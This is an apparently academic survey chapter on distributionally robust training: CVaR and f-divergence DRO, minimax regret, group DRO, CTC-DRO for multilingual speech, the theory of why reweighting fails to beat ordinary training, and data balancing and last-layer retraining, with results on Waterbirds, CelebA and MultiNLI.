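Classifiers are usually judged by their error rate, which is the average of a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one (the 0-1 loss). Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for this loss, ranking models by their worst case over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by their average, as long as the worst case is below 100%.

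This is because the opponent's best weighting depends only on whether the model gets each example right. It gives all errors one weight and all correct answers a lower one, so the worst case depends only on the share of errors and rises with it.

The same holds for CVaR, for which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give a short proof. If a model's error rate is $e$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples contains all the errors, or consists of nothing else, so

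$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\{1,\; e/\alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha = 20\%$, a model with an error rate of 5% has a CVaR of 25%, and a model with an error rate of 8% has a CVaR of 40%. CVaR is higher than the error rate but ranks the models in the same order, except that all models with error rates above 20% tie at 100%. A trainer who uses this worst case to choose between models, or to choose a setting such as the strength of regularization, will make the same choice as one who uses the average.

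A group set can reverse the order of the two models. Suppose group A is 90% of the data and group B is 10%. The first model is wrong on 1% of A and 41% of B, which gives the overall rate of 5%. The second is wrong on 8% of each. The first model is still better on the average and on CVaR, but the second is better on the worst group, with an error rate of 8% against 41%. This happens because the opponent can no longer put extra weight on the errors alone. To put more weight on B's errors, it must increase the weight of every example in B by the same factor, including those the model gets right.

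The result without groups need not hold if the model randomizes its predictions. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at least four of the five right on every example. Each classifier alone has a 10%-CVaR of 1, because its errors make up the worst tenth of examples. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, average accuracy is still 90%, but the chance of an error on any example is at most 20%, so the 10%-CVaR falls to 0.2. They also prove that randomizing never makes CVaR worse at a given average error rate. Randomizing spreads the errors over more examples without reducing their number, so it is more useful to a person who relies on many predictions than to one who gets a single medical diagnosis.

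So far, the flexible set has done no harm, since the trainer ends up with the same ranking of models. The harm comes from the loss used in training. An error count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimize, so trainers use a smooth substitute, or surrogate, such as cross-entropy. The common surrogates are "classification-calibrated", meaning that minimizing their average gives the most probable label for every input, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Hu and colleagues proved that minimizing the worst case of these surrogates over an f-divergence ball leads to the same predictions.

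To see why, suppose 70% of the examples at some input are positive, but a classifier predicts negative there. The positive examples have the higher loss, so the opponent gives each of them at least as much weight as a negative one. Positive examples then make up at least 70% of the weighted data at that input. Minimising a calibrated loss there means predicting positive, so the classifier cannot be a solution. This argument fails with a group set. If two groups contain similar inputs but mostly different labels, raising the weight of one group can reverse the majority label.

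For real models, which have limited data and flexibility, Hu and colleagues proved that any solution of the divergence-ball problem (strictly, any point where its gradient is zero) is also a solution of ordinary training with a "steeper" loss, whose gradient is the original loss's gradient multiplied by a factor that never falls as the loss rises. The steeper loss is usually calibrated too, so minimizing it still favors the best classifier for the training distribution, but it is more sensitive to outliers. In regression, by contrast, the trainer usually cares about the same loss at training and test time, so a steeper loss can provide real robustness, though it is still more sensitive to outliers.

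Their experiments used linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5. The table shows three of them: Adult (predicting income), Letter (letters of the alphabet) and Satimage (satellite images). "Worst mix" is the test error after the opponent changes the class proportions within the same radius, and the "class set" is a group set that allows exactly these changes. Figures are error rates in per cent.

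| Dataset | Test data | Ordinary training | Divergence ball | Class set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | original mix | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 |
| Adult | worst mix | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter | original mix | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
| Letter | worst mix | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | original mix | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Satimage | worst mix | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

The divergence ball had a higher average error than ordinary training on all eight datasets. The rankings by average and worst-case error agree, so its worst-case error was no better either, although the method was designed to reduce it. The class set raised the average error on Adult and Letter but improved robustness. On Satimage, it raised the average error by seven points without improving robustness.

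Despite these theorems, a divergence ball or CVaR can still help in classification when the model cannot fit every region. Such a model has to favour some regions, and a steeper loss changes which ones. This helped in Duchi and Namkoong's simulation with a rotated boundary. But the theorems mean we can't generally expect training against a worst case over examples to produce a different and more robust classifier.

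### Outliers and wrong labels

The better a model is, the higher its loss on a mislabelled example, so an opponent looking for high losses will find the labelling mistakes. The ten losses in the comparison of ambiguity sets were eight of 0.1, one of 1.0 and one of 3.0. Their CVaR at 20% is 2.0, of which the example with loss 3.0 contributes 1.5. If that example is mislabelled, three quarters of the objective rewards the model for learning the wrong label.

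Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested this explanation on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, both CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining examples, both DRO methods were accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got slightly worse and DRO got much worse.

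The label flipping is stronger evidence than the data cleaning. Removing the examples that an ordinary model gets most wrong discards bad labels, but also correct labels that are hard to predict, so the "clean" data were easier for both reasons.

Their method, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), sorts the losses in each batch, drops the highest fraction $\varepsilon$, and applies DRO to the rest. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$ in the ten-loss example, it drops the 3.0, and the 20% CVaR of the other nine losses is 0.6. But if the 3.0 came from a correct example in a rare group, DORO has dropped an example it was meant to protect.

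If $\varepsilon$ is at least the true share of outliers and the fourth moment of the loss is bounded, the excess worst-case loss from contamination is provably at most of order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for chi-square DRO. No method can improve on these rates. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ these factors are about 0.03 and 0.3, so contamination can do far more damage to the chi-square version, which depends on the squares of the largest losses.

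Zhai and colleagues also ran tests on CelebA, a set of portraits, and CivilComments, a toxic-comment detection task, each with 16 overlapping groups. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

On CelebA, plain CVaR helped the worst group but cut average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. Outliers do not seem to explain the whole drop, since the chi-square version averaged 83.9% without DORO and 82.2% with it. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of 0.5% worked best there, and larger values eventually lowered both average and worst-group accuracy.

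The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, yet every method did best with an $\alpha$ many times that size. Protecting every possible 0.8% of the data did more harm than good, and the settings that worked gave no guarantee for the smallest group. The researchers needed a validation set with group labels to find those settings. They tried several ways of choosing a model without group labels and found none satisfactory.

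Knowing the groups during training does not solve the problem of wrong labels either. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, and the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. The group sizes help explain the drop. The flips mislabeled about 1,050 landbirds on land as waterbirds, while only about 39 of the 56 real waterbirds on land kept their correct label.

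They then confined the errors to the minority groups. KNN-RAD, an earlier method, handles noise by correcting labels to match those of similar examples. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% when 10% of the minority labels were wrong to 7.5% when 60% were. This drop is understandable, because at 60% most of an example's neighbours in its own group are also mislabelled.

POTER, the method Jo and colleagues propose, chooses weights by comparing the training data with a small validation set that has correct labels and known groups, rather than by using the loss. It uses this set to build a reference distribution in which the minority groups have a large share. Within each class, it finds the way to move the training examples onto the reference examples with the lowest total transport cost. Each training example gets a score $f_i$, which measures how much that cost would rise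 if the example had more weight. The final weights are proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply they differ, and the model then trains as usual on the weighted data. A landbird on land labelled "waterbird" resembles none of the reference waterbirds, so it gets a low weight even though its loss is high.

With 60% of the minority labels wrong, POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds, and 84.8% on CelebA against 63.7% for KNN-RAD. The trusted validation set makes this possible. When there are two possible labels, a group with 60% of its labels wrong looks exactly like a group with the opposite true labels and 40% wrong, so the group's training data alone is not enough to tell which labels are right.

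### Groups whose loss cannot be lowered

A group can have a high loss even when its labels are correct, if the inputs do not contain enough information to predict them. We can add noise to group B in the two-group example, so that its correct answers scatter around 1 with a variance of 1, while A's are still exactly 0. The expected loss on B becomes $(1-t)^2 + 1$, and no prediction can bring it below 1.

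At $t = 0.5$, A's loss is 0.25 and B's is 1.25. B's loss stays above A's until $t$ reaches 1, so group DRO moves to $t = 1$. This raises A's loss from 0.25 to 1 to cut B's from 1.25 to 1. With a smaller variance $v$, the solution moves less, to $t = (1+v)/2$.

The remedy is to minimize the largest regret. A model's regret on a group, also called its excess loss, is its loss on that group minus the lowest loss that any allowed model has there. Here the lowest losses are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the regrets are $t^2$ and $(1-t)^2$, the same as the losses before we added the noise. Minimizing the larger regret gives $t = 0.5$ again.

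| Prediction | Loss on A | Loss on B | Regret on A | Regret on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0.1$ (ordinary training) | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| $t = 0.5$ (lowest worst regret) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $t = 1$ (lowest worst loss) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether $t = 1$ is a mistake depends on the reason for minimizing the worst-case loss. If the aim is to protect against a change in group shares, $t = 1$ mostly guards against noise that no model can remove. But a follower of Rawls could defend it, because B's members bear their whole loss, including the noise, and are better off with a loss of 1 than 1.25.

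Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, apply this idea to any ambiguity set:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \Big\{ L(\theta, Q) - \inf_{\theta'} L(\theta', Q) \Big\}.$$

Subtracting the best loss matters here because the opponent now chooses the $Q$ with the most avoidable loss. It would make no difference to ordinary training, where it lowers the average by the same amount for every model. The subtraction also improves the statistical guarantees. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the part of the worst regret that comes from having only $n$ examples shrinks as $1/n$, whereas the worst-case loss of DRO can approach its optimum no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

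Agarwal and Zhang show that regret can also mislead, using an example with three models to choose from and two distributions.

| Model | Loss on first distribution | Loss on second distribution | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects model 2, while DRO selects model 3, which is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the second. Most people would agree with DRO. Minimax regret selects model 2 because it compares both models with model 1's perfect score on the first distribution, which neither can approach. If that score comes from overfitting, the choice between models 2 and 3 depends on an irrelevant model.

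The trainer also has to find the best loss for each distribution, in principle by training a separate model on each. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of distributions, which is fine for a few but not for many.

Estimates of a group's best loss are unreliable when the group is small. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) worked with patients who had undergone different medical tests, so some groups' records contained less information about the outcome. They estimated each group's best loss by cross-validation, then lowered the estimate by a margin for uncertainty, since too high an estimate would hide a group's avoidable loss. On a national health survey, with test results divided so that the groups' best losses differed, their method had a worst-group loss of 0.590, compared with 0.622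 to 0.696 for the alternatives. Part of the gain may come from a new network design they also introduced. When the groups kept their original tests, their best losses were closer together, and group DRO on the features that all patients shared had a lower worst-group loss than the new method (0.523 against 0.548).

Konti and colleagues' method had a slightly higher worst-group loss than the alternatives on heart-disease data from four hospitals, each restricted to different features. They suspect the cause is poor estimates for the smallest hospitals. For the Swiss hospital, which had 123 patients, the margin lowered the estimated best loss from 0.237 to 0.027. The method then treated nearly all of that hospital's loss as avoidable, which is the error that using regret was meant to correct.

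Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, worked out fairly exactly how much DRO loses by ignoring regret in linear models. Their models predict $m$ outputs from $p$ inputs, and the data may shift by a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, DRO, minimax regret and even ordinary training all achieve the best possible rate of regret. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, ordinary training can do arbitrarily badly. DRO is still optimal up to a constant factor when there is one output, but with many outputs its worst regret can exceed the optimum by a factor of about $\sqrt{\min\{p, m\}}$ or more, which is roughly ten for 100 inputs and 100 outputs.

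Minimax regret achieves the optimal rate, but so does the much simpler method of ordinary training with a penalty of $\varepsilon^2$ times the square of the largest factor by which the predictor can stretch an input. This method does not require estimating the best loss under each distribution. No one knows whether an equally simple method works for neural networks.

### Groups whose losses cannot be compared

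Loss can differ between groups for reasons largely unrelated to how well the model serves them. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found this in *CTC-DRO* when they trained speech recognizers on several languages at once. A common loss for this task is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short slice of audio, the model assigns a probability to every character and to a blank. Many slice-by-slice sequences reduce to the same transcript, and the CTC loss is minus the logarithm of their total probability. Each sequence's probability is the product of its slice probabilities, so longer recordings tend to have higher losses even if their transcripts are just as accurate.

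In the speech data Bartelds and colleagues used, Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the model recognized best. Dividing the loss by recording length did not fix this. The languages also differ in how much of their loss is unavoidable, and Bartelds and colleagues knew of no reliable and practical way to estimate that part for speech, so they could not use regret.

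The usual algorithm for group DRO makes this problem worse. It repeatedly multiplies each group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. If one language's loss stays above another's by $d$, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{\eta d T}$ over $T$ updates. Any lasting gap, whatever its cause, eventually moves nearly all the weight to one language. In the training runs that Bartelds and colleagues plotted, a single language had nearly all the weight for long periods.

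CTC-DRO modifies group DRO to compute each language's loss on batches with about the same total length of audio, roughly 50 seconds. It also divides the loss in the exponent by $q_g + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant (not the CVaR fraction), so that a language with a large weight gains weight more slowly. If the losses are fixed and every weight stays positive, the weights settle where $q_g + \alpha$ is proportional to $L_g$. For two groups with losses 3 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, this gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, whereas group DRO would end with 1 and 0. A large $\alpha$ makes CTC-DRO behave like group DRO.

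Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained speech models on five sets of six languages, and on larger amounts of data for two of the sets, which makes 14 comparisons. Group DRO raised the average character error rate in all 14. In seven of them, it also raised the error rate of the worst language, which it was meant to reduce. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 and had the lowest average in 13. In one comparison, the worst language was Cantonese, with an error rate of 66.9% after ordinary training, 105.4% after group DRO (extra characters can push the rate above 100%) and 48.1% after CTC-DRO. The averages over the six languages were 19.5%, 38.8% and 16.4%.

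By the test at the start of this section, pessimism accounts for most of the performance that group DRO gave up here. Another model did better on both the worst language and the average, so a conflict between the languages cannot explain the drop.

The smoothing matters more than the equal batches. On the set that includes Japanese, one of the two models had a worst-language error rate of 57.5% with both changes, 84.6% without the equal batches and 102.1% without the smoothing. But smoothing only limits the damage from losses that are not comparable. A language whose loss is high because its recordings are hard for any model to transcribe still gets more weight than it can benefit from.

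## Training on the worst known group, and when reweighting changes nothing

Group DRO did badly on speech partly because the languages' losses were not comparable. But it can raise worst-group accuracy by tens of percentage points on the image and text tasks for which Sagawa and colleagues developed it. That gain usually depends on keeping the model from fitting every training example, though, and simpler methods often do about as well.

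### The algorithm

Group DRO uses group labels only during training, and the finished model does not need them. The algorithm starts with equal group weights $q_g$ and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances, and an example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Update the weights by the rule already described for speech: multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; x, y)}$ and rescale.
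3. Move the parameters downhill on this example's loss, in proportion to the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

The two $\eta$s are step sizes. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples.

In the earlier two-group example, the prediction $t = 0.1$ has a loss of 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B. One update for each group with $\eta_q = 0.5$ raises B's weight from 0.50 to 0.60, and $t$ moves towards B's answer. If $t$ overshoots 0.5, A has the larger loss and starts to regain weight. The process settles at $t = 0.5$ with equal weights.

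For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that averaging the parameters over $T$ steps gives a model whose worst-group loss approaches the lowest possible value. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The error also grows slightly faster than the number of groups. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the guarantee does not cover them. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which was unstable in some settings. The gradual update avoids this instability and adds less than 5% to the training time.

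### Results on three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", so a model can score well by looking for these words. Splitting each of the three answers by whether a negation word is present makes six groups. The smallest group, pairs with a negation word in which the second sentence follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

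They started from networks pretrained on other data, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and trained each in up to three ways. The figures are test accuracy in per cent, with the average first and the worst group second.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | to convergence | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
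| Waterbirds | stopped early | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | to convergence | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| CelebA | stopped early | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | to convergence | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | stopped early | 82.8 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

After training to convergence, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Training losses were close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing to correct. The models did badly on new examples from the rare groups because they had memorized the training examples without learning what those examples had in common. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as no better than ordinary training here. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points ahead.

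The strong penalty adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda$ at 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA instead of the usual 0.0001. The model can then no longer fit every training example, and ordinary training and group DRO fail on different ones. On the Waterbirds training set, ordinary training kept 97.6% average accuracy but only 35.7% on the worst group, while group DRO kept 97.5% on the worst group. Regularization alone therefore greatly reduced worst-group accuracy, and it helped only when combined with group DRO. Stopping early, after one pass over the images instead of 50 or 300, had a similar effect. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did.

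Even with the strong penalty, small groups overfit more. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by minimizing

$$\max_g \left\{ L_g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},$$

where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. At $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to push the rare group's loss further down. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the worst group gained about one point at almost no cost.

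Finally, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty, stopping time and size adjustment together and added a third method, importance weighting. This classical technique multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its probability in a target distribution to its probability in the training data. Their target gave every group an equal share, so they sampled the groups equally often.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Importance weighting | Group DRO |
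|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points. Some loss is expected when the mix of data stays the same, because the background helps predict the bird in that mix. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression, but this leaves open whether the average must always fall.

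Group DRO doesn't need exactly correct groups. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related label, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant labels, such as smiling. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups.

### Fixed weights and changing weights

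If the losses are convex, some fixed weighting of the groups gives the same solution as DRO, under mild technical conditions. In the two-group example, each group gets half the weight. But finding the right weights is as hard as solving the DRO problem, and weighting the groups equally is only a guess. On MultiNLI, the worst group performed worse with equal weighting than with ordinary training.

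With non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, and a simplified version with three models shows why it works.

| Model | Loss on first point | Loss on second point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

DRO selects model 3, whose worst loss is 0.6. Training with fixed weights never selects it, because one of the two points must have at least half the weight, and the model that is perfect on that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. Model 3's weighted loss is always 0.6. Convexity would rule this case out, because a model halfway between models 1 and 2 would then have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points and would beat model 3.

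Group DRO changes its weights in response to the losses, so unlike importance weighting, it is not tied to the minimum of any one weighted average. This difference matters only until the training losses are close to zero.

### Why the weights stop mattering

If a model has zero loss on every training example, its weighted loss is zero however the examples are weighted. Many different models may fit all the examples this well, so which one training finds must depend on something other than the example weights.

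Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, made this precise for a large family of methods they call generalized reweighting. The family includes any method that, at each step $t$, gives each example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ and updates the model to reduce the weighted average of the losses. The weights may be fixed or may depend on anything earlier in training. Ordinary training, importance weighting, CVaR and group DRO all belong to this family.

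Their simplest theorem has four premises:

- The model is linear, $f(x) = \langle \theta, x \rangle$, with more parameters than training examples.
- The training inputs are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
- Training uses gradient descent on the squared loss.
- The training loss goes to zero.

Under these premises, all generalized reweighting methods that start from the same parameters end at the same parameters. A second theorem shows that the last premise holds if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight settles at a positive value.

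The proof is short. One step of gradient descent is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \big( f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i \big)\, x_i .$$

Each training step changes the parameters by a sum of multiples of the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The total change after any number of steps is also such a sum, so $n$ numbers describe it completely. Fitting the $n$ examples exactly imposes $n$ equations on these numbers. Because the inputs are linearly independent, the equations have exactly one solution. The example weights therefore affect the path and speed of training, but not the exact fit it reaches.

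For any number $c$, the parameters $(1-c,\, -1-c,\, c)$ fit both $x_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ with answer 1 and $x_2 = (0, 1, 1)$ with answer −1. Starting from zero, gradient descent can only reach sums of multiples of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the only one that fits both examples is $x_1 - x_2 = (1, -1, 0)$, where $c = 0$. Gradient descent reaches this solution whether the examples are weighted 50% and 50% or 99% and 1%.

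Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the theorem on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all reached zero loss and converged to the same parameters. Adding a small penalty on the distance from the starting parameters ($\mu = 0.1$) did not change this. With a penalty a hundred times larger, the loss no longer reached zero and the three methods produced different models.

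They extend the result to very wide neural networks, whose parameters move so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. This requires stricter assumptions: fully connected layers, a smooth activation function, a particular starting point for the last layer, and example weights that converge to positive values. On any new input of bounded size, the gap between the outputs of the reweighted and ordinary networks then shrinks to zero as the width grows. With a penalty, if the final training loss is below $\epsilon$, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A penalty therefore has to worsen the fit noticeably before reweighting can make much difference.

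Classifiers need a separate argument because their usual loss, the logistic loss, never quite reaches zero. Training keeps reducing it by making the parameters larger. Suppose they have grown to length $R$, and let $m$ be an example's margin, its score in favour of the correct class when the parameters are rescaled to length 1. Its loss is then about $e^{-Rm}$, and giving it a weight $w$ changes this to

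$$w\,e^{-Rm} = e^{-R\,(m - (\ln w)/R)} .$$

Giving an example weight $w$ has the same effect as reducing its margin by $(\ln w)/R$. For a weight of 100, this reduction is $4.6/R$, which approaches zero as $R$ grows. A linear model then approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible, which depends only on where the examples lie. The weights lose their effect because the loss falls exponentially with the margin. Zhai and colleagues point to a loss that falls as a power of the margin instead, which lets the weights keep influencing a linear classifier.

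### Where the premises fail

The title of Zhai and colleagues' paper is broader than its theorems. The theorems describe where training ends up if it continues long enough. Sagawa and colleagues' best group DRO models did not reach that point, because a penalty or early stopping kept the training loss well above zero.

Even without early stopping, training can end far from its limit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained the last layer of several networks for ten times the usual number of steps and found that it still had not reached the maximum-margin classifier. In theory, the distance may shrink extremely slowly, as $\log\log t / \log t$ after $t$ steps. The weights can influence the model throughout that time.

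The networks also differ from those the theory covers. ResNet-50 is neither fully connected nor infinitely wide, and real networks change their internal features during training, which the linear approximation excludes. This may be why group DRO had its 17-point lead on Waterbirds even when the network classified every training example correctly. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They also cite studies of real applications in which reweighting methods rarely beat ordinary training even with early stopping, so reweighting may not help even where the theorem doesn't apply.

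### Large models and the cost of memorizing

The theory suggests that larger models should benefit less from reweighting because they fit their training data more easily. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this with importance weighting in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. On CelebA, their narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in the test set. Wider networks that fitted all the training data had lower average error but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group.

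Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. In their simulation, each of the 3,000 examples has 100 inputs that carry noisy information about the label and another 100 that carry very clear information about a spurious attribute. The attribute agrees with the label for 90% of the examples. A model that relies on the attribute gets the other 300 wrong and has to memorize them, while a model that relies on the noisy inputs gets about 480 wrong (16%). Relying on the spurious attribute therefore leaves less to memorize, and large models in the simulation did rely on it.

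Reweighting does not change these counts, but discarding majority examples does. If all four groups have 150 examples, the spurious attribute predicts the wrong label for 300 of the 600, while the genuine inputs do so for only about 95. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network. Their average errors were about the same (11.1% and 11.3%). With balanced data, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average.

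Surprisingly, throwing away 96% of the data helps. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers a geometric explanation that does not involve memorization. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two classes' closest examples. Suppose one class has 10,000 examples and the other has 100, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −3.5 and 3.5. The most extreme example typically lies about 3.9 from the centre in the larger class and about 2.5 in the smaller. This shifts the boundary by about 0.7 towards the smaller class and raises that class's error rate tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%. Cutting the larger class to 100 examples moves the boundary back to the middle. If the distributions have no tails, as when they are uniform, the extremes hardly depend on the number of examples,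 and discarding data makes no difference.

### Balancing the data

These results raise the question of whether group DRO is worth the trouble. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared it with balancing the groups, either by sampling them equally often or by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

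| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| Equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Discarding examples | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 |

On the first three datasets, the balancing methods match group DRO within the variation between runs. Discarding examples was about eight times faster per pass over the data and did not depend on regularization. When the researchers did not allow early stopping or strong penalties, discarding examples lost 1.5 points on average over the four datasets, while equal sampling lost 12 and group DRO lost 10.3. The theory predicts this because removing examples changes which models fit the data, while reweighting does not.

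MultiNLI is the exception. Only 7% of its training pairs contain a negation word, so the shortcut is minor, and a balanced subset would keep only about 4% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing so much data hurts more than removing the shortcut helps, and that group DRO does better because it can make the small correction that a mild bias needs.

Ordinary training, in the first row of the table, reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, against 63.7% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. A wider search over settings therefore removed most of group DRO's advantage on that dataset. That search used group labels to choose the final model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, ordinary training lost 15.6 points of worst-group accuracy and group DRO lost 14.9. They conclude that group labels are more valuable for choosing a model than for training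 it.

A cruder option, which needs no group labels, is to balance the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that this can backfire. Discarding landbirds until the two classes are the same size also cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Sampling the classes at equal rates avoids that loss, but on CelebA and CivilComments the early gain in worst-group accuracy vanished over long training, probably because the model saw the same few minority examples repeatedly. The best method on Waterbirds and CivilComments was to combine the two, discarding part of the larger class and then sampling the classes at equal rates from the remaining data.

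### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute. If those features already include the shape of the bird, changing how much the last layer relies on each one may be enough to improve accuracy on the worst group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested whether the features include shape by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. This raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even for a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

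Their method, deep feature reweighting, trains a network in the ordinary way, discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. The new layer is a logistic regression, which takes minutes to fit. Kirichenko and colleagues give these average and worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
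| Waterbirds | 98.1 / 74.9 | 93.5 / 91.4 | 94.2 / 92.9 |
| CelebA | 95.3 / 46.9 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 |
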